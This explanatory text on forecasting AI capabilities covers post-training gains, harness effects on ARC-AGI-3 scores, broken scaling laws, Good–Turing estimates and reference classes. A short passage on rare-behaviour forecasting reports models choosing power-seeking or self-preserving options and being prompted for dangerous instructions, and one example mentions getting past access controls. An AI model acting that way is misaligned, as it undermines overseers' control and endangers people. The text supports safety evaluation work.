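Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure the effect of such changes. They studied tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and would have needed compute C′ to reach it without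 the technique, the gain is C′/C. In the invented example, one unit of post-training has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten, so its gain is 10.

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Some of their other estimates are below.

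| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
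| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would. However, the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and they do not have much confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds taken from whatever models others had compared. The gains also apply to a much narrower range of tasks than those from extra pretraining. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of over 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, but the factor for two broader science and engineering benchmarks was only "over 6".

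Techniques that improve a model without repeating its pretraining are cheap, so people other than the developer can apply them to a model already in use. A forecast of what a model can do at release may therefore be too low a year later. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

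Their survey predates the largest change of this kind, which came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Such models get much more reinforcement learning in post-training, which rewards them for good answers, and they write out a long train of thought before replying. Before these models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods they could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and reasoning techniques would cut the pretraining cost to $20 million without raising the post-training cost. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between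 benchmarks.

Developers then increased this kind of post-training quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pretraining cost. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than another year. A trend fitted to the models of that period, whether against date or pretraining compute, includes a contribution from post-training that was growing at an unsustainable rate.

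### The index before and after o1-preview

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows how this looked to an outsider. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader 15 months later, scores 130.0, a rise of 3.8 points. o1-preview, released less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 135.8, a further rise of 5.8 points. (The smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scores slightly higher.) A straight line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches only 130.7 by that day. Measurement error in o1-preview's score does not easily explain the difference, because its 90% interval is 132.2 to 139.3.

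Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, though. The record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose 3.5 points between the end of February and June 2024, before any reasoning model was available. Extending the trend from those last four months alone would have given a forecast of 132.6, which is within o1-preview's interval. One of Epoch AI's own fits puts the acceleration in April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and shows a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. Because so few models set records, the estimated date of the break depends a good deal on the data and the method.

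The cause is also hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. On those three, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On the capabilities index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the rest by 6. But within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to produce reasoning text, and they used more compute on each answer. Because these three components of u changed together, comparing release dates cannot separate their effects.

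The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but adds that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up by the same amount.

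### A better model from less compute

GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025 and scored 137.6 on the index. GPT-5 followed in August and scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It thinks OpenAI heavily post-trained a smaller model because that brought larger gains for the money, and because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had. A forecaster who considered only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly weaker than GPT-4.5.

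The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are counted too, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So even compute can succeed or fail as a predictor depending on whether the forecaster counts experiments.

Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. An earlier Epoch AI table lists 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about an eighth as much. Yet Grok 4 scores three points lower than GPT-5 on the index. The table labels both compute figures speculative.

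### Two scores for the same model

A score can also change when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and goals by trial and error, and the score reflects how few moves the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to save between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize published both sets of results on the day OpenAI began to release Astra.

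| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two columns are 62.7% and 99.9%. A forecaster who knew Astra's parameters, training text and loss exactly would still have needed to know which harness the question was about.

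The effects of thinking effort and harness do not add up, unlike those of compute and post-training in the invented example. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the other, where scores are already near 100%. In the standard harness, low effort did worse than none. Adding a fixed allowance for thinking time therefore cannot correct a forecast.

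OpenAI had already tried a similar change on an older model. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that such changes raise scores.

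Mixing the two set-ups produces a false trend. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the rise is 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large improvement in one generation, but anyone who extrapolated from 7.8% and 99.9% to other tasks would be treating a change of software as a change in the model.

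The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI's settings are probably more relevant to forecasting what customers will be able to do, but keeping the set-up the same matters more when measuring a trend over several years.

### Back-tests and wider intervals

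Epoch AI back-tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and measured how well each predicted the next six months of releases. Using one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models worked best across the three accelerating measures, but on any single measure several other curves did about as well. The back-test was good evidence that progress had sped up, but it did not settle how fast progress would continue.

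The winning method also benefits from hindsight. Nobody outside the laboratories could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because none had been released. Methods do well in a back-test if they handle changes already in the data, but the next change may involve a variable that has so far stayed constant.

A more modest remedy is to widen the forecast's intervals. Most methods of fitting scaling laws produce a single best curve, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian alternative. A Bayesian forecaster weighs many possible curves by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the data, and reports a range of outcomes. The range covers uncertainty about the curve's shape, but not a change in u unless the forecaster has allowed for one.

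In the invented example, a forecaster who thinks developers may add anything from zero to three units of post-training should give a range of 62% to 88%. The width of that range comes from the forecaster's judgement about developers' plans, not from the four past models. Someone who had never heard of post-training would have had no reason to choose that range. A forecast that states its condition may be more useful, such as 73% if post-training keeps growing by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute. Readers who know more about the developer's plans can then adjust it.

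### Changing one variable at a time

A more direct approach is to change one variable and hold the others constant. In the invented example, if a developer trained two models with the same post-training and a tenfold difference in compute, their log-odds would differ by 0.5. This would show that the fitted slope of 1.0 combined the effects of compute and post-training. OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-5.6 Sol, holding the model and the games constant, but it changed two settings and so measured their joint effect.

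Outsiders can sometimes use released models in place of an experiment. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. The post assumes that Meta's methods changed little in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect pretraining compute. It then applies the resulting curve to GPT-4.5, assuming that model had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. If so, pretraining compute still had its usual effect, and GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 because other variables changed. This argument holds only if OpenAI's models respond to compute in the same way as Meta's.

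Experimenters can only vary factors they have thought of. Their results may also not hold at other scales, as with chain-of-thought prompting, and Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains they measured change as training compute grows. A developer can repeat the experiment at several model sizes and extrapolate the effect, but this requires many more training runs.

### Curves that can bend

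Instead of measuring the omitted variables, a forecaster can use a formula that allows for sudden changes of slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single break, the formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, x is the quantity that grows, and a is the limit that y approaches. On a graph of y − a against x with logarithmic axes, the curve is nearly straight on each side of the break, with slope −c₀ before it and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break adds a bracket with three more constants.

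With enough breaks, such a formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on larger values of x than those used in the fit. It extrapolated best on 75% of 20 language tasks, compared with 10% for the next best of the four simpler formulas tested. Unlike the simpler formulas, it can also represent scores that get worse before they get better. But it needs more data. With results from only eight sizes of GPT-3, it worked on some tasks but not on many others, because the scores varied too much between training runs.

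To find where the method stops working, they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 random seeds for each amount of training data. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The formula extrapolated this correctly only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past that point. To check whether noise was to blame, they repeated the exercise with noise-free simulated data and still needed points up to about 415 examples.

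The formula shows why. For a sharp break with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 2, (x/d)^(1/f) at half the distance to the break is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The last bracket then lowers the curve by only 0.02%, which no experiment would detect. At twice the distance to the break, it lowers the curve by 75%. For a gradual break with f = 1 and the same c₁, the bracket already lowers the curve by 17% at a tenth of the distance, so a forecaster with good data might notice the break coming.

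Caballero and colleagues conclude that nobody currently has a way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. Measurements from before a sharp break also often do not improve the forecast after it. This is a reason to fit the forecast only to data from recent models, provided the forecaster can tell that a break has occurred.

Even a curve with a break in the right place assumes that the break occurs at a particular value of x. Developers created the training methods behind o1-preview and could then apply them to models of various sizes. The methods did not become available as a result of some model reaching a certain amount of compute. On a graph of score against training compute, GPT-5 is above GPT-4.5 and probably to the left of it. A curve through both points would have to fall as compute increases, wrongly implying that OpenAI could improve its next model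 by training it with less compute.

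## Estimating new abilities by counting past cases

A forecaster who cannot measure or even name the omitted variables can still make a frequency-based forecast, which estimates the probability of an event from how often similar events happened before. Statisticians call the set of past cases the reference class. This method requires no theory of what caused the events, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so past cases can be used to predict the next one.

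### Laplace's rule

The simplest count concerns a yes-or-no question. If k of n past cases turned out a certain way, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will too at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the rule through Laplace's example of someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. The plain share of sunrises is 100%, but three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace treated the daily chance of a sunrise, p, as fixed but unknown, and began by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. He then weighted each value by the probability it gave to the observations, p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), and took the average. This gives the formula above, which equals 4/5 after three sunrises. The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure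 to the record and then taking the share of successes.

Of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, 28 did not improve smoothly as loss fell. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases, one smooth and one irregular, which gives a probability of 29/48, or 60%, that the next task will be irregular. The raw share is 61%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. The imaginary cases hardly change the estimate here, but they matter more when there are few real cases. For example, an event that never happened in ten cases gets a probability of 1/12, or 8%, instead of zero.

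The 60% estimates how often a smooth curve would be the wrong tool, not how likely a sudden new ability is, since breakthroughs were only one of the irregular patterns. The estimate is valid only if the next task resembles the 46 tasks, which came from well-known benchmarks, and researchers test it on similar models. A test designed to detect a dangerous ability may not meet these conditions, and the interval of 46% to 74% does not account for that.

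### The chance of seeing something new

Laplace's rule works only if the forecaster has already decided what to count. For abilities that nobody has named, a better model is the unseen-species problem from ecology. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts that by the early 1940s a naturalist named Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years.

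Corbet's records contained evidence about species he had never caught. If he had caught 118 species only once, he had probably missed many others about as rare. Linguists have a similar problem with vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted estimated the number of words Shakespeare knew but never used, by treating his known works as a sample and each different word as a species.

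The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose testers let people use a new model freely, log 200 things it does, and sort them into kinds. In this invented log, 30 kinds appear once, 14 twice, 6 three times and 3 four times. The other four kinds appear 20, 25, 30 and 37 times. The chance that the next logged behaviour will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%.

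This works when the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each of the 200 observations is then equally likely to have come last. Thirty of them have no match elsewhere in the log, so any of those thirty would have been new if it had come last. The chance that the last observation was new is therefore 30/200, or 15%, and the chance for the next one is only slightly lower.

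*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the underlying identity. If a kind has probability p, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average chance that the next observation is of a new kind is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The number of kinds seen exactly once in n + 1 observations, divided by n + 1, has the same average, so a forecaster can estimate this chance without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

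*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) reports that statisticians have proved the method performs nearly as well as an estimator with advance information about the true probabilities. But 30 is a small count, and a standard error formula gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22% for the invented log.

The estimate predicts how often new kinds of behaviour will appear, but not what they will be. The next new kind could be writing limericks about tax law or getting past a company's access controls. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort behaviours into kinds. If a colleague reclassified ten of the 30 rare behaviours as variants of common ones, the estimate would fall from 15% to 10%, even though the model had done the same things.

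### How far ahead the estimate reaches

Good–Turing looks one observation ahead, while Corbet wanted to look two years ahead. In 1956, Good and Toulmin published a formula for this. Let Φ₁ be the number of kinds seen once, Φ₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and let t be the size of the future sample divided by the size of the past one. Then

expected number of new kinds = tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

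For another two years of trapping, t is 1, and Corbet's counts give 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For the next 200 behaviours in the invented log, the four common kinds cancel out, so the formula gives 30 − 14 + 6 − 3 = 19 new kinds. That is fewer than 30, which is 15% of 200, because new kinds become rarer as the testers find more of them.

The formula fails when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t grow too fast. For the next 400 behaviours, t is 2, and the kind that appeared 37 times adds 2³⁷ to the total. The formula predicts more than 130 billion new kinds among 400 observations.

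Orlitsky and colleagues fixed this by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which shrinks the weights on common kinds. One of the versions they analyse predicts about 30 new kinds in the next 400 behaviours, which is plausible given 19 in the first 200. They proved that such estimates can work for values of t up to a multiple of log n, where n is the number of past observations, and that no other method can work for much larger values in the worst case. By their error bound, doubling t at the same accuracy requires squaring the number of past observations. If 200 observations were enough for one value of t, twice that value would require about 40,000.

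The method also requires past and future observations to come from the same distribution. Corbet could use his counts to estimate how many new species he would find in another two years in Malaya, but not in two years in Brazil. For a language model, the distribution depends on the model, its users and what they ask. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how many unnoticed abilities a released model has than to forecasting the abilities of a larger successor.

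### Unseen-species estimates for language models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the method to what models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin formula to estimate how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries.

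GPT-4o named fewer different theorems than the older GPT-3.5 (702 versus 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 versus 1,064). To test the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three quarters of the answers and closely predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained.

That test covered future samples up to three times the size of the past one, but the published totals are extrapolated to 100 times its size. With 600,000 requested theorem names, log n is only about 13, so the guarantee of Orlitsky and colleagues offers little support for extrapolating that far. Li and colleagues report that the estimates level off at around t = 80. This does not show that the models had no more theorems to name, because the formula uses a fixed number of terms and its estimates must level off eventually, however many theorems a model can name.

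The totals also depend heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named only 120 different theorems, with an estimated total of 201. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters named 1,035, with an estimated total of 1,331. The small Llama model probably gave more varied answers to that request, rather than knowing over six times as many theorems. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed and the estimated numbers. They also note that a model can name a theorem without understanding it. If an ability appears only in response to a kind of prompt that nobody in the sample uses, its probability in that sample is zero, so counting more cases will not reveal it. Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 may have been close to this case before people began asking for it.

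*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a related idea to safety tests. It calculates an upper bound on the chance that a session will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound is valid whenever they stop testing. It also covers sessions with several different failures, which the standard Good–Turing estimate does not directly cover. In one experiment, a failure counted as new if its description was not similar enough to any earlier one, so the bound depended on a similarity rule, just as the invented log depends on its sorters.

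Both studies sample from existing systems. No published study seems to have applied an unseen-species estimator to the abilities that appear from one generation of models to the next. Such a study would need a log of the abilities people discovered in each generation, sorted by a consistent rule, and some reason to think the next generation would add to the log in the same way.

### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

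*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, takes its reference class from outside AI. It counts sudden jumps in technological trends and measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

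They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 (32%) |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Chess programs had no discontinuity of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Some classifications are matters of judgement, but Katja Grace, one of the researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if closer study added or removed more than three events.

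If 12 of 38 trends had discontinuities, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance that the next trend will have one. But AI Impacts looked for technologies that its researchers or others suspected had progressed suddenly, then chose measures for which they could find data, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 apparent big jumps among 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, and thought that even this might be too high.

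The 32% also refers to whole histories, some of them centuries long. For predicting the next record in a trend, a more relevant figure from the same study is that, on average, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. At that rate, ten new records would have a 13% chance of including at least one such discontinuity, if they were independent.

To apply these numbers to AI, a forecaster has to assume that an AI trend resembles the historical ones, which differed from one another. Large discontinuities occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose.

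Measuring jumps in years of progress causes another difficulty when the trend is fast. For years, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. Ten years of progress at that rate would be 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. A new model that suddenly raised the time horizon tenfold would be only about two years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, even though it would badly surprise a developer who had prepared safeguards for the trend.

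### Years without success

Counting also works for something that has never happened, if the forecaster can count failures. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wanted a starting probability for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI research since the field began in 1956, and that this effort had not yet produced AGI.

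At the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also changes to 99% if one counts months instead of years, which should make no difference. He therefore replaces Laplace's initial chance of 1/2 with a smaller one, 1/N. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

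1 / (N + n/v)

A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster with each failure, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

To choose N, Davidson uses other reference classes. One is a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he takes 1/300 as a conservative estimate for the first year. Another is notable open conjectures in mathematics, of which mathematicians solved about 1 in 170 a year. He considers all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

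If N is 300 and v is 1, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364 and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also tries counting units of effort instead of years. He expected research staff and computing power to grow quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials than the same number of past years. His central estimate rises to 8% when he counts researcher-years and 15% when he counts compute. After weighting these versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrives at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

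Davidson's method assumes that each year, or each unit of effort, has the same unknown chance of success. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic. He leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to the goal because he intends the result as a starting point, to be combined with that evidence later. The omission matters a great deal in practice. In the yearly version, five more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2025, would lower the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/369, even though language models went from failing most school maths word problems to earning medal-level marks in competitions over that period.

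A forecaster could use the same method for any named ability that no model has yet shown. The forecast would depend mostly on the choice of N, so the forecaster would need to find past goals of comparable difficulty.

### From a small test to mass use

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send billions. If none of the thousand produces a certain harmful behaviour, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.1% chance that the next query will. The developer learns little from this estimate, because it would be the same whether the behaviour occurs once in ten thousand queries or never.

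Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even when the chance is one in a million. Otherwise they sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour.

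Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−s)

where c and s are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding score, with the number of queries in place of compute. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve.

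Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, even though the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in the test.

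In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used the top ten queries in small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

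Those results mostly concern the probability of one exact harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also varied the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts that used the bell curve.

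These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A trial release can help because it collects queries from real users, but attackers change their methods when their attacks are blocked, and users find new purposes for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

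The method also works only for a behaviour that developers have named and can recognise in an answer. They can use it to predict, for example, that a model that refused a thousand requests for dangerous instructions will probably comply with at least one of the next hundred thousand, but they cannot use it to identify other behaviours to look for.

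## Arguments for and against frequency-based forecasts

A forecaster can count past cases without knowing what caused them, and supporters consider this the method's main strength. Critics answer that the forecaster must first decide which cases to count, and that there may be no suitable cases for predicting the abilities of future AI models.

### The case for counting

*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a blog post on forecasting, distinguishes an inside view from an outside view. Someone taking the inside view breaks a project into steps, estimates the length of each, and concludes that the project will take six weeks. Someone taking the outside view ignores the steps and looks up how long similar projects took. Suppose 20 earlier projects were also expected to take six weeks but took ten on average. The outside view gives a forecast of ten weeks. The forecaster does not need to know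 whether illness, faulty equipment or optimism caused the delays, because the average already includes their effects. In the notation used for scaling curves, this forecast averages over the omitted variables, u.

Counts also give probabilities that anyone can check with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The count's score is a baseline that a theory has to beat. Suppose that 60 of 100 new tasks turn out to improve irregularly with scale. A forecaster who relied on a count and gave every task a 60% chance of doing so would score 0.24. Another, who had a persuasive theory of why tasks improve irregularly and gave every task 95%, would score 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A theory that separated the two groups well enough for a forecaster to give 90% to the 60 irregular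 tasks and 10% to the others would score 0.01.

Supporters value frequency-based forecasts because detailed stories mislead people. An account of how an ability will arise sounds more convincing as it gains steps, although each step makes the whole account less likely. If an account has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the previous ones, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Some supporters also argue that even a fairly bad reference class is more reliable than the best inside view.

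Critics object that the experiments supporting frequency-based forecasts used new cases very similar to past ones, such as predicting how late people will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they finished in earlier years. They also complain that forecasters now use the term "outside view" for other methods, including extending trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Some of these methods may be useful, but the evidence for frequency-based forecasts does not support them.

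One proposed test of a reference class is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the comparison is only an analogy. But the test is easy to pass when the class is very mixed. AI Impacts' 38 technological trends include ships, explosives and chess programs, so an AI benchmark hardly stands out among them. The average frequency in such a varied class may not describe any particular member well.

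### Several reference classes for one event

Every event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which one the forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The blog post *Multitudinous outside views* illustrates it with the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un, then 37. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. In his family, his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant than either group, and dictators of small nuclear powers more relevant still. Narrowing the class further, to those who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, leaves only Kim.

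The choice of reference class can greatly change a forecast about AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of choosing and combining classes gave answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates for sudden progress in technology vary less. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 32% of its trends, while the separate count of 50 technologies suggested 8%.

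A common reply is that forecasters should consult several reference classes and combine the results, as *Multitudinous outside views* recommends. But forecasters who agree on the estimate from each class can still disagree on the final forecast if they combine the estimates differently. The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 is about 8%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.4%, roughly 20 times smaller.

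Commenters on the post asked how much weight to give each reference class, and one offered $100 for a solution. Another pointed out that nobody can list all the candidate classes. Just 20 past cases have over a million possible subsets, even if a forecaster ignores other kinds of evidence. The post's author, an experienced forecaster, replied that a forecaster needs a causal model, rather than weights, to decide which past cases are informative.

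That reply partly weakens the case for frequency-based forecasts, because the forecaster still needs some idea of what makes two cases similar, even without a model of how each event happened. The forecast may still be useful, since a rough theory of similarity is easier to defend than a detailed theory of how a network acquires an ability.

Narrowing the reference class to more similar cases makes the estimated frequency less precise, because fewer cases remain. Suppose that sudden jumps occurred in 30 of 100 loosely similar cases and in 3 of 5 very similar ones. The first class gives a frequency of 30% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the second gives 60% with a standard error of about 22 points. The smaller class may be more relevant, but its estimate is compatible with true frequencies from roughly 20% to 100%.

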